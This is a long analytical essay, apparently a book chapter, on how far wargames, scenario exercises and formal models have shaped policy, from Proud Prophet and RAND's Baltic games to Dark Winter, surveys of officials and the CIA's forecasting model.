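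Ball, for example, wrote in his note to Rusk that the game had "demonstrated" that bombing would not work, but Wheeler, an American general playing North Vietnam, could not demonstrate that. He did show that a capable officer in Hanoi's position could see good reasons to hold out, which should have worried people who assumed that Hanoi would give in. Ball turned out to be right about the bombing, but if Wheeler had surrendered in the second move, LeMay could have used the game in the same way to argue that bombing would work.

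Thomas Schelling defended games on different grounds. He said that a real game needs at least two groups deciding separately, without access to each other's plans, because only then can they misread each other. He compared a signal to a face hidden in a drawing. The artist cannot judge how hard the face is to find, because he put it there and cannot stop seeing it. In the same way, the Blue players who sent the carriers could not judge whether an outsider would recognise an offer of talks. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020) reproduces his more general 1987 version of the argument, that a person cannot list "the things that would never occur to him", however rigorous the analysis.

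William Jones, who later wrote RAND's guide to gaming, answered the charge of ersatz history. He argued that designers could start from current news and add future equipment, because quarrels such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus tend to last. He thought this was an imperfect way to plan forces, but better than some others, such as planning to refight the last war.

Schelling and Jones had a good case for playing games, but they did not answer Levine's main objection. An official deciding whether to send a signal needs some idea of how likely it is to fail, and a single game in which it fails shows only that failure is possible.

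### Proud Prophet

Schelling had wanted to put leaders through a superpower crisis during Kennedy's presidency, but McNamara opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling proposed the idea again to Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They agreed to a game that would test the country's existing war plans. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the Army War College's journal War Room, reconstructs what followed, mainly from the accounts of two people who were there. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who advised Weinberger on strategy, helped create and run the game. Paul Bracken, an academic, was one of its chroniclers.

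Play began on 13 June 1983 and continued around the clock for twelve days. Several hundred people from the armed services, the CIA, the State Department and the military commands took part. Schelling led the umpires. Weinberger and General John Vessey, who had succeeded Jones, secretly made the main American decisions, while Karber and a retired Air Force general stood in for them. Weinberger feared that the players would behave differently if they knew, and that a leak would alarm the Soviets.

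Blue followed NATO's actual doctrine of flexible response. If conventional forces could not stop an invasion, NATO would deliberately escalate to nuclear weapons, and if that failed, it would launch an all-out nuclear attack.

The war in the game started with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. The Soviets and their allies invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviets replied in kind, and the front stabilised, but both sides moved on to larger weapons that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. Next they fired strategic weapons at military targets and hit cities nearby. They used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither side trusted the other. Weinberger finally ordered an all-out attack, and half a billion people died.

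NATO's planners had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but in the game Red, the team playing the Soviets, did not accept one. The War Room article infers that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But Red's players were also Americans, including Pentagon staff and intelligence analysts, and they used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game could therefore show that these Americans did not expect the Soviets to stop, but not what Soviet leaders would have done, which was Levine's complaint about ersatz people.

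Bracken says that Weinberger and Vessey found many of the strategic ideas irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, and that these were "immediately thrown out". They included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive). *Proud Prophet*, an encyclopedia article, goes further and states that the whole idea of controlling nuclear escalation fell out of favour among policymakers, who turned to conventional forces and missile defence. Elsewhere Bracken claims more modestly that Weinberger mainly learned that the country was "woefully unprepared to deal with a crisis".

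The Pentagon released the Proud Prophet after-action report in 2012, heavily redacted and without the findings or their real-world implications. One remaining line states that signals that seem clear to one side are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game", which supports Schelling's argument for playing games. But the released text does not show that Weinberger or Vessey abandoned any doctrine.

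### American doctrine before and after the game

If the two men did reject early nuclear use, official doctrine did not reflect the change. NATO kept flexible response, including the option to use nuclear weapons first, until 1991. In 2013 the Pentagon still retained the ability to launch US missiles while under attack.

The idea that escalation could be controlled survived too. In the mid-1980s civilians in Weinberger's Pentagon were trying to add more limited options to the war plan. In January 1988 Vessey, by then retired, signed *Discriminate Deterrence*, the report of a government commission that Albert Wohlstetter co-chaired. It called for the ability to make selective nuclear strikes against an invading Soviet army. Vessey may have had reservations about parts of the report, but his signature is hard to reconcile with the claim that Proud Prophet had convinced him nobody could control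 a nuclear war.

Some of the changes that people credit to Proud Prophet had begun before the game. Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, three months earlier. NATO governments had promised larger defence budgets in the late 1970s, and in 1982 the US Army adopted a new doctrine for striking deep behind a Soviet offensive.

A better candidate for a decision influenced by Proud Prophet is NATO's move in October 1983 to withdraw 1,400 nuclear warheads from Europe. It came only a few months after the game and reduced the stock of short-range weapons that commanders would have used early in a war. But NATO had started the review behind that decision well before the game in June, and its governments wanted to reassure voters who were protesting against the arrival of new American missiles.

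The administration's language is no better as evidence that the game changed policy. Reagan was saying that nobody could win a nuclear war in the spring of 1982, more than a year before the game. His tone towards Moscow softened further in January 1984, but by then he had also attended a briefing on the war plan, which he called sobering, and was about to run for re-election.

Weinberger could still have privately resolved never to recommend early nuclear use while leaving the doctrine unchanged. NATO had reasons to keep the threat even if he no longer believed in carrying it out. The public record is consistent with either a private change of mind or no change.

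### Explaining the different reputations

In the Hoover Institution podcast, Schneider explains Sigma's failure by arguing that games influence people who have not yet formed an opinion. McNamara already wanted a limited bombing campaign in 1964, so he treated the game as one more piece of information. She contrasts this with the Berlin games that Schelling ran at Camp David, which Kennedy's officials reportedly recalled during later crises.

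Her explanation does not fit the Berlin example very well. Kennedy's advisers had been arguing about nuclear weapons and Berlin all summer before Schelling ran his game in September 1961. And the evidence that the game had influence comes from an interview that Schelling and his colleague Alan Ferguson gave decades later. Her explanation works only slightly better for Weinberger. The Pentagon was still considering several competing strategies when he agreed to the game in 1981, but Reagan ordered preparations for protracted nuclear conflict more than a year before anyone played it.

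Weinberger's part in Proud Prophet might have made a difference, since he gave the orders that led to half a billion simulated deaths. Davison's players also said that responsibility had made them cautious. But Bundy and LeMay played in the Sigma games and criticized them afterward, so taking part is not enough to persuade a policymaker.

A better explanation is that Sigma's lesson was harder to accept than Proud Prophet's. To act on Sigma, the Johnson administration would have had to risk losing South Vietnam in an election year, with no better plan to offer. Weinberger could accept the lesson of Proud Prophet without giving up anything he wanted. Nobody was about to use nuclear weapons in Europe, and the game strengthened the case for conventional forces that the Reagan administration was already buying. Because no war followed, we can't know whether the game would have changed how he acted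 in one.

People have also judged the two cases by different standards. They call Sigma a failure because of a decision, Johnson's bombing of North Vietnam, but they call Proud Prophet a success because Bracken and Karber describe a change in what Weinberger believed. Ball's note from 1964 is stronger evidence of a change in belief than either man's later account, even though Ball was half persuaded beforehand. Proud Prophet also looks less successful when judged by decisions, because for another eight years NATO kept the doctrine that Weinberger had followed in the game.

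## Have wargames and scenario exercises moved policy since the Cold War?

The Pentagon kept its report on Proud Prophet secret for 29 years, but RAND put the results of its best-known recent wargame online in early 2016, less than a year after finishing the first series, and took the game to NATO commands and the US Congress. Such public games have given officials numbers to repeat and made some dangers harder to ignore. It is more difficult to show that the games changed what officials believed, because the policies people credit to them mostly followed real attacks, which would have alarmed the same officials anyway.

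### RAND's Baltic games

In March 2014, just after the annexation of Crimea, three RAND employees wondered what would happen if Russia attacked NATO's eastern members. They first assumed NATO would easily repel the attack, according to Cindy Regnier's *Preparing for War*, a study based partly on an interview with a RAND researcher. They could find no analysis that had tested this assumption, so David Shlapak and Michael Johnson designed a game.

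RAND's Baltic wargames used paper maps and dice because the available models suited armies fighting along a continuous front, whereas a Baltic war would involve small forces moving across mostly empty country. Shlapak and Johnson, in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, describe a map divided into hexagons 10 kilometres across, with a counter for each ground battalion. Each turn covered 12 hours. About 20 people played NATO and 10 played Russia, including officers, defence officials and RAND analysts. The designers had scored each unit's strength from its weapons, from tanks down to light machine guns. When units fought, RAND's umpires used these scores and tables of combat results to decide the losses.

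The scenario gave NATO about a week's warning, enough to fly in light infantry but not to bring up any tanks. Russia attacked Estonia, Latvia or both with about 25 battalions, all in vehicles. The Russian troops could drive around NATO's infantry, which usually could not even retreat. NATO's aircraft did a lot of damage, but they also had to fight Russian air defences and had too little time to stop the advance. In every game, Russian troops reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both in 36 to 60 hours.

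The Russian forces in the game reached Tallinn in three to five turns, or about 36 to 60 hours. The designers assumed that a Russian column on an open road would move at about 8 kilometres an hour, so it would take about 25 hours to cover the 200 kilometres from the border to Tallinn if nobody resisted. The whole NATO defence therefore delayed the Russians by between half a day and a day and a half.

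RAND then played the game with stronger NATO forces. Shlapak and Johnson concluded that about seven brigades, three of them with heavy armour, might prevent a quick defeat. The three armoured brigades would cost about $2.7 billion a year to run, plus up to $13 billion if the Army had to buy all their equipment new.

### What NATO decided

On 10 February 2016, days after RAND published its report, NATO's defence ministers agreed to put more troops in the east (NATO 2016). At the Warsaw summit that July, NATO's leaders settled on one multinational battalion each for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The report can hardly have produced the ministers' decision within a week, but RAND had been briefing the Pentagon since 2014 and had played the game with American commands in Europe. Regnier adds that NATO's Secretary General gave the report to every ally's ambassador.

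Some people close to the debate thought the games had mattered. In the transcript of a Washington briefing, the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Baltic Security after the Warsaw NATO Summit* (2016), one of the commission's advisers says the study "certainly shaped thinking" before the summit, but he does not say whose. Regnier, however, calls a direct influence on NATO's decision "particularly elusive".

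The force NATO chose suggests that its leaders had not accepted RAND's main argument. RAND wanted enough armour to deny Russia a quick victory. NATO instead sent a tripwire, a force too small to stop an invasion but multinational enough to bring other allies into the war. In a speech that June (NATO 2016), Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said the battalions would signal that an attack on one country would trigger a response from the whole alliance. He said NATO's military planners had proposed them because of Russia's use of force in Europe.

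Johnson told the Helsinki Commission that December that this was not enough. The three battalions in the Baltic states faced 54 in Russia's Western Military District, a ratio of 1 to 18. The usual military standard was one defender to three attackers, which would require 18 battalions, roughly the number in seven brigades.

Another, simpler explanation for the decision is that the Baltic governments had been asking for allied troops for years, and in 2014 Poland asked for 10,000. Regnier reports that France's ambassador to NATO described the Warsaw decision as a compromise between meeting the Baltic states' requests and not provoking Russia. Latvia's defence minister said that NATO already knew about the weakness RAND had found.

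The United States came closer to RAND's advice. The Obama administration asked Congress to raise spending on reassuring European allies from $789 million to $3.4 billion, much of it for an armoured brigade that would rotate through Europe, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). Officials prepared the request while RAND was briefing the Pentagon, so the games may have influenced it. Defense Secretary Ash Carter told senators that the reason was "a Russia that is threatening western Europe", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

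Even a single number is hard to trace to a wargame. In May 2015, nine months before RAND published its results, General Petr Pavel, who chaired NATO's military committee, warned that Russia could conquer the Baltic states within two days, according to Business Insider's *NATO is beefing up the defenses of its frontline states against Russia*. He may have heard about the games, but Ukraine's president had already reported Vladimir Putin's boast that Russian troops could be in the Baltic capitals in two days.

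The people who most clearly changed their minds worked at RAND. The Dupuy Institute's *Throwing the Dice* (2019) quotes an article in which one of them, Karl Mueller, wrote that the team gradually and "rather disconcertingly" realised it was ahead of most official planning.

### A game NATO was sure to lose

Regnier argues that the games made sending troops seem like the only sensible policy, so looking for a direct effect on one decision misses how they worked. The organisers built the scenario out of fears that Western security experts already had. They left out diplomacy, nuclear weapons and fighting outside the Baltic region, any of which NATO might have used to deter Russia or respond to an attack. She concludes that NATO was "sure to lose" this game. Officials and journalists then cited the game as if it were a scientific experiment.

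*In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) had already answered similar criticisms from the analyst Michael Kofman. RAND had assumed only that an invasion was plausible and would have consequences so serious that NATO should prepare for it, not that it was likely. The teams playing Russia chose their own strategies. Some attacked through Lithuania, as Kofman thought Russia would, but most preferred to stay further from NATO's forces in Poland. When RAND tested the stronger NATO force, it also made the Russian force 60 to 80 per cent larger, and Russia still could not win quickly.

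The last reply is the best, because the same rules gave a different result when NATO had different forces. But Regnier is right that the organisers looked for a remedy mainly by changing the forces and their weapons, so the remedy they found was more forces. A game about diplomacy might have failed too, but this game could not show whether it would.

Congressman Michael Turner asked NATO's top commander, General Philip Breedlove, about the study in February 2016. According to the U.S. Congress transcript, Breedlove praised RAND's analysts but said that a study's findings are "tied a lot to how you have been given the problem". The result depended on which forces were in place when the war began. With better intelligence, he said, NATO could move troops earlier, and that might change the outcome. He used the question to ask for more intelligence and more troops in Europe.

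Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly tested the game's assumptions. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, found that Russian forces were worse equipped and trained than the wargamers had expected. The forces also had supply problems from very early on, which raises doubts about whether Russia could reach the Baltic capitals quickly. But Russia had expected Ukraine to collapse, and RAND's researchers thought Russia would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. Russian troops did reach the outskirts of Kyiv within days, though they never took the city.

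In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NATO agreed to enlarge its eastern battalions to brigades where necessary. The war moved NATO further towards RAND's recommendation than the games had, even though the Russian army proved weaker than the one in the games.

### The Taiwan games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Its report *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports that the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most scenarios. But even when they won, the defenders lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy.

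The missile results were easier for an official to act on. American players typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, according to Defense Daily. They ran out first of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which bombers can launch at an invasion fleet from a safe distance. In slides posted by the House of Representatives' committee on China, CSIS assumed a stock of 440 and reported that players used them all in three to seven days. At that rate, three weeks of fighting would take between about 1,300 and 3,100. The total depends on the players' tactics and on what the rules let each missile do. Still, an official can compare it with the country's stockpile, and has no similar way to check a game's finding that Hanoi will not give in.

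The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, played a Taiwan wargame on the television programme *Meet the Press* in 2022. In April 2023 it ran one for members of the House committee on China. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said afterwards that the game showed the need to arm Taiwan "to the teeth". He had already been saying this before the game, so his remark is better evidence of symbolic use than of a change of mind.

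Schneider and Ganz wrote in September 2024 that the United States had not increased its munitions stocks despite the warnings from such games, and that Taiwan had not significantly changed its plans for resisting an invasion. They blamed entrenched interests in the Pentagon for the American failure. But stocks can be slow to reflect a change in policy, because manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver a missile and the armed forces keep using missiles in the meantime.

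Spending plans have changed more than weapons stockpiles. A December 2022 law made it easier for the Pentagon to sign multi-year contracts for missiles, and in July 2025 Congress approved about $25 billion for munitions. In November 2025 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed about $40 billion of extra defence spending over eight years.

The timing is weak evidence that the games contributed to this. Congress passed the 2022 law a month before CSIS published its report, when the war in Ukraine was already using up American weapons. By 2025 the United States had also fired many missiles in the Middle East, and the Trump administration was pressing Taiwan to spend more. The games may have helped officials decide which missiles to buy, because the war in Ukraine gave them little reason to choose an air-launched anti-ship missile that Ukraine did not have and had little use for. But officials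 could have learned the same thing from the Pentagon's own secret games.

A game's scenario also affects which purchases its results seem to support. An invasion game draws attention to anti-ship missiles, while a blockade game draws it to fuel and shipping. In CSIS's *Report Launch*, an event about later games on a Chinese blockade, the designers describe calculating each week how many merchant ships were available, how many got through and how their cargo affected Taiwan's energy supply. Players then made decisions for the next week, for up to 20 weeks.

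### Dark Winter and smallpox vaccination

Exercises about disease have a similar history. In June 2001, a Johns Hopkins University biodefence centre, CSIS and two other organisations ran Dark Winter, a two-day exercise at an air base near Washington. Former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack. Doctors had eradicated the disease more than twenty years earlier, few Americans were still immune, and the players had only about 12 million doses of vaccine.

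The designers assumed that 3,000 people would catch smallpox in the attack and that each patient would infect ten others. Without effective control, cases would rise to 30,000 in the second round of infection, 300,000 in the third and 3 million in the fourth. In a paper published later that year, modellers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assumed three new infections per patient. At that rate, the fourth round would have had 81,000 cases. This would still be a disaster, but health officials would have a much better chance of containing it by vaccinating the people around each patient.

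Randall Larsen, who helped design Dark Winter, later described briefing Vice-President Dick Cheney about it on 20 September 2001, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington. He said he had taken a test tube of harmless powdered bacteria into the White House to show how easily someone could carry a biological weapon. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the government would vaccinate about half a million military personnel against smallpox and offer the vaccine to a similar number of health workers.

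Dark Winter's route to Cheney is better documented than most routes from an exercise to a senior official, although it depends on the designer's own account. But the government had already ordered 40 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and by late 2002 the government was preparing to invade Iraq, which it feared might have smallpox. Dark Winter probably gave Cheney a vivid picture of a danger that officials already took seriously, and the real attacks made them willing to act on it.

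Most of the health workers declined because the vaccine occasionally had serious side effects, the government was slow to arrange compensation and nobody had caught smallpox. Only about 40,000 civilians were vaccinated. Health workers, unlike soldiers, could not be ordered to accept the vaccine, so they had to believe that the threat justified the risk.

### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a new influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants found that the country would run short of protective equipment and that agencies disagreed about who was in charge. That October, Johns Hopkins and its partners held Event 201, an exercise about an imaginary coronavirus. When COVID-19 reached the United States a few months later, the country had most of the problems that had come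 up in the exercises.

Christopher Dougherty, who used wargames in his work on the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy, calls these exercises "an ironic historical footnote" in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*. He thinks games often fail because the right people don't attend. Senior officials can rarely spare three days, and organisers invite people who already agree with them. He adds that organisers relax after the game, when players are most interested in what they have learned. Some of the pandemic exercises also seem to have been guided discussions in which nobody had to make a decision and deal with the results.

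Dougherty quotes the Naval War College's findings from Urban Outbreak, a 2019 game about an epidemic in a city. Some players became argumentative when the scenario did not fit their previous experience, even after other experts in the room had vouched for it. They then tended to overlook useful resources and guidance.

The 2019 exercises also had little time to affect policy. Crimson Contagion ended in August, and even a convinced health secretary could not have persuaded Congress to pay for masks and had them made by January. But officials had received similar warnings from earlier exercises. Preparing for a pandemic meant spending money every year on something that might not happen for decades, so officials could believe the warnings and still put other things first. The sponsors of Dark Winter faced that problem only briefly, because the anthrax letters arrived four months after their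 exercise.

### What publicity adds and what it costs

A secret game can affect policy only if the few people who see its results are persuaded, and any of them can suppress it. Schneider and Ganz point out that President Johnson's staff may have shielded him from the Sigma games, whereas the White House could hardly miss Taiwan games that were on television and in the *Wall Street Journal*. Allies and legislators can also cite a public game. Regnier describes journalists repeatedly asking Stoltenberg about RAND's findings during 2016, so NATO had to keep explaining its plans. CNAS got similar results from a Baltic exercise with 50 senior American and European officials, but offered general insights instead of firm recommendations. Regnier found that this exercise had less effect.

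Johnson wrote in a comment on Small Wars Journal that the RAND team had kept the report to 16 pages "so that it would be read". They titled their popular version, published in War on the Rocks, "Outnumbered, Outranged, and Outgunned: How Russia Defeats NATO".

People stated the finding more strongly as they repeated it. In the 2016 report, Russian troops reach the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 60 hours. Later that month, Turner, questioning Breedlove, spoke of the Baltics "perhaps being available within 60 hours" to Russia. In December, Johnson told the Helsinki Commission that no Russian player had needed more than 60 hours to defeat NATO's forces and surround the Baltic capitals. Those capitals include Vilnius, which the report's main result does not mention. Reaching the outskirts of a capital also doesn't mean an army can take it, as Russian troops later found at Kyiv.

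Dougherty wants wargamers to tell better stories. He would replace "Logistics were an issue" with a headline about a frustrated commander whose offensive failed for lack of supplies. He notes that *The Cobra Event*, a novel about bioterrorism, got President Clinton interested in the subject, and he credits it with prompting the national medical stockpile. If he is right, a story can influence a president without any game behind it, which is a good reason to be careful with stories. Dougherty warns against overselling but would allow wargamers to "push the envelope" when the danger is great enough, an exception that most people who run games about war or plague will think applies to them.

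Money strengthens this temptation. In PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), Schneider says organisations have changed the rules of games to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. She mentions news reports of wargames in which the Air Force needed new bombers and fighters to win. A reader who sees only the headline cannot tell whether the designers tested any cheaper way to win.

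Kofman suspected RAND of making a case for a bigger Army. Mueller and colleagues replied that the project had begun as an internal argument at RAND, that the Army and Air Force had sponsored it only later, and that it was about where to put existing forces. That answers the charge that the Army ordered the result. But RAND's report estimated the cost of adding three new armoured brigades to the Army, and Johnson listed that option first when he briefed the Helsinki Commission.

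## What makes officials believe a model?

The congressman who repeated RAND's "60 hours" did not need to know about the hexagons and combat tables behind it, and many officials probably also learn a formal model's results without learning how it works. When researchers ask American officials which kinds of research help them, the officials rank formal models near the bottom. Yet almost all of them know the theory of mutual assured destruction, and most believe it.

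The historical cases suggest that officials act on a model mainly when it comes with a remedy they can adopt without giving up much that they want. Accuracy seems to have mattered less, partly because officials seldom find out whether a model was right.

### What officials say about models

In 2011 two political scientists, Avey and Desch, surveyed people who had held senior national security posts under Bill Clinton and both Presidents Bush. They tried to contact 915 people, and 234, or about a quarter, answered (*2011 Policymaker Survey*, 2013). That is a high response rate for people of this rank, and Brent Scowcroft's signature on the invitation probably helped.

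A project on international relations at the College of William & Mary then ran a larger survey in late 2017. It received answers from 625 officials, this time including people who worked on trade and foreign aid (TRIP 2018). Avey, Desch and four colleagues published an article on the results in 2022.

| Kind of research | "Very useful", 2011 | "Very useful", 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Area studies | 66% | 48% |
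| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 53% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 40% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 64% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 36% |
| Operations research | 16% | Not asked |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% | 7% |
| Formal models | 4% | 10% |

In 2011, 59 per cent of officials surveyed thought formal models were not very useful or not useful at all. In the second survey, just over half did. The improvement may only reflect a change in the sample, because the second survey included trade and aid officials, who are more used to economists. The *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) cannot show whether opinion really improved, because its survey had no question about research methods and only 8 per cent of the people contacted replied.

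Avey and Desch found that the higher an official's rank, the less likely he or she was to think formal models useful, according to a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, *Why do policy makers hate international relations scholarship* (2013). LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) reports that the gap between what scholars offered and what officials wanted also tended to be wider among more educated officials. Avey and Desch suggest that people who know advanced techniques are more aware of the limits of those techniques.

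The Monkey Cage's writer thought the choice of topic and unclear presentation were bigger problems than the method. The later TRIP survey partly supports this. When officials were asked what stopped their colleagues from using academic work, 56 per cent called lack of time a very significant obstacle, 45 per cent said the same of work that was too abstract, and only 11 per cent said so of work that was too quantitative.

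### What the surveys miss

An official asked about "formal models" may think of equations in a political science journal, but might count a Pentagon exchange model as operations research. Of the 2011 respondents, 64 per cent found operations research at least somewhat useful.

People can also absorb an idea without knowing or caring that it came from a model. In the 2011 survey, 99 per cent of officials knew the theory of mutual assured destruction. Of those who did, 86 per cent were at least somewhat confident that it was correct, and 56 per cent said it influenced their work. More than half had read about it in scholarly books such as Thomas Schelling's. When asked for an example of useful research, several officials named Schelling, and one named the Naval War College's Global War Game. Another official called computer modelling of international conflict "a complete waste".

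These answers are less contradictory than they look, because an official can admire a simple illustration, such as Schelling's householder and burglar, and still have no use for a theorem. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, a critique of mathematical work on security, Walt (1999) distinguishes early writers like Schelling, who used simple formal illustrations, from later ones who put far more weight on proofs.

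But the familiarity of mutual assured destruction doesn't show that models persuaded anyone of it. Eisenhower and Bundy reached much the same view by thinking about what a few hydrogen bombs would do. Most officials in the survey could not have separated the influence of models from that of such reasoning. When Avey and Desch asked how they used social science arguments, 69 per cent said as intellectual background and only 13 per cent said they applied them directly. This is close to Carol Weiss's view that research mostly reframes problems.

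### How people respond to a new result

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher can record a belief, present evidence and record the belief again. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine an old belief with new evidence. In a simple case:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the result. Variance measures uncertainty, so *k* is large when the person was unsure and the evidence is precise.

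Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds 4. If the study is as uncertain as her own belief, *k* is one half and she should move to 3. If the study's variance is three times that of her belief, *k* is a quarter and she should move only to 2.5.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested this on 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of programmes such as school meals. They then saw made-up results that were better or worse than they had expected, with narrow error margins, wide ones or none. After seeing the results, they gave their probabilities again.

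Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants in general changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid too little attention to the margins of error, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

Vivalt and Coville estimated how much these habits would distort someone's beliefs after six studies. A typical participant would expect a gain of 4.5 points where Bayes' rule gives 4.1, and would put the likely range at 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2. Researchers showed much the same biases as policymakers. People did better when they saw each study's sample size instead of its error margin, so modellers might make uncertainty easier to understand by changing how they describe it.

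If defence officials behave in the same way, they will trust a precise-looking result with doubtful inputs too much. In the silo dispute, a briefer who showed only the estimate of 80 surviving missiles, and left out the 640 that other assumptions gave, would probably have changed his audience's beliefs nearly as much as a measured figure would have. The finding about good news is harder to apply to defence officials. Most people want more children in school, but an officer who wants a new missile may see a frightening result as good news.

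### Numbers and overconfidence

Intelligence agencies have long avoided giving probabilities as numbers, partly for fear that leaders would think the numbers more scientific than they are. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security professionals. Contrary to that fear, those who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information than those who saw probabilities in words.

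The experiment suggests that a number alone does not persuade officials to support a policy. It did not test the effect of the source's authority, which may be large. In a separate experiment, TRIP asked officials to imagine that 52, 74 or 93 per cent of international relations experts thought a policy would benefit the United States. The share who said this would make them more likely to support it rose from 27 to 56 to 77 per cent. Officials may overstate how much they would defer to experts in practice, but they have reason to ask who endorses a calculation they can't check.

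Friedman and colleagues also found that when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose judgement was poorest to begin with.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found large overconfidence in 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty countries, collected at four military colleges. When these officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. Nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every judgement.

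Overconfidence of this kind would reduce the effect of even a good model. Suppose a wargame produces a result that is three times as likely if a bombing campaign will fail as if it will succeed. An official who was 90 per cent sure of success should become 75 per cent sure, and would presumably still bomb. If he had been only 58 per cent sure, the same result should lower his confidence to about 32 per cent.

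These were quick answers to survey questions, and officials may be more careful at work. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the forecasts too cautious. But he found that two minutes of training made officials noticeably less overconfident, which suggests that many had never had a reason to check whether they were overconfident.

The officials Friedman studied were especially prone to accepting false claims. The same tendency may explain some answers to the 2022 survey, in which Avey and colleagues asked 123 officials how likely China was to use military force against Taiwan's territory or forces within a year. The average answer was about 25 per cent, and China did not attack. One peaceful year cannot prove that estimate wrong, but anyone who gave it every year would expect an attack about once every four years. Such officials may more readily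 believe a model that predicts an attack than one that gives reasons for calm.

### The CIA's forecasting model

In the 1980s the CIA began using a formal model whose predictions the agency could check. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had designed it to forecast political decisions, such as the size of a government's budget. For each faction, experts on the country place what it wants on a numerical scale, then estimate how much power it has and how much it cares about the decision.

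Suppose a finance ministry wants a budget of 20, the ruling party 50 and the army 90. Multiplying each faction's power by its concern about the issue gives weights of 36, 30 and 30. The model's starting forecast is the weighted median, which is the party's 50. The program then calculates which factions would gain by challenging others and which would give way, moves them accordingly, and repeats this until the positions would change little.

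Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, reports that Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, tested such a model more than 1,200 times and found it accurate 90 per cent of the time. Feder also said it hit "the bull's eye" twice as often as the analysts who had supplied its data. This partly answers the complaint that the model's accuracy came from the experts, since it did better than those same experts.

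The 90 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because conventional forecasts were also right about 90 per cent of the time, according to an earlier article by Feder in the CIA's journal. The model's advantage was precision, but outsiders can't easily judge how large that advantage was, because many of the cases were secret and somebody had to decide what counted as a hit. Bueno de Mesquita also had a business selling such forecasts.

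A simpler method might have done as well. In the budget example, a weighted average of the three positions gives 51, almost the same as the model's starting forecast. When political scientists compared several models on European Union decisions in a 2006 book, simple averages of this kind did at least as well as most of the elaborate bargaining models.

Even if Feder's figures are right, they did not persuade the agency. Bueno de Mesquita repeats Feder's explanation that analysts saw mathematics as a job for methodologists rather than part of their own work on a country. In the 2011 survey, only 21 per cent of officials had heard of Bueno de Mesquita's general approach. Of the 45 who rated its accuracy, 9 per cent were very confident in it.

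### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

The airport police in Los Angeles adopted a game-theoretic model much more readily. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program built by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to decide where to put road checkpoints and when to send dog teams to each terminal. The police wanted patrols that an attacker could not predict, and people are bad at making random choices.

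The problem is like the raider's choice between an airbase and a depot, except that the attacker can watch the guards for weeks before acting. Suppose there are two terminals and one dog team. If the dogs are at the other terminal, the attacker gains 3 by striking the busy terminal or 1 by striking the quiet one. He loses 1 if he meets the dogs.

If the team tosses a coin each day, an attack on the busy terminal is worth 1 on average (half of 3, minus half of 1). If the team goes to the busy terminal two days in three, an attack on either terminal is worth only 1/3 on average. Even an attacker who knows these odds can do no better. The real program handled many more locations and several types of attacker, and used the police's own estimates of how bad each attack would be.

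RAND's mathematicians had hoped to give this kind of advice in the 1940s, and it worked here because the question was small. The program had to produce the next day's schedule. Officers could overrule it when an assignment was impractical, and nobody had to accept a new theory of terrorism. Weiss had expected research to have a direct effect on narrow decisions like this one.

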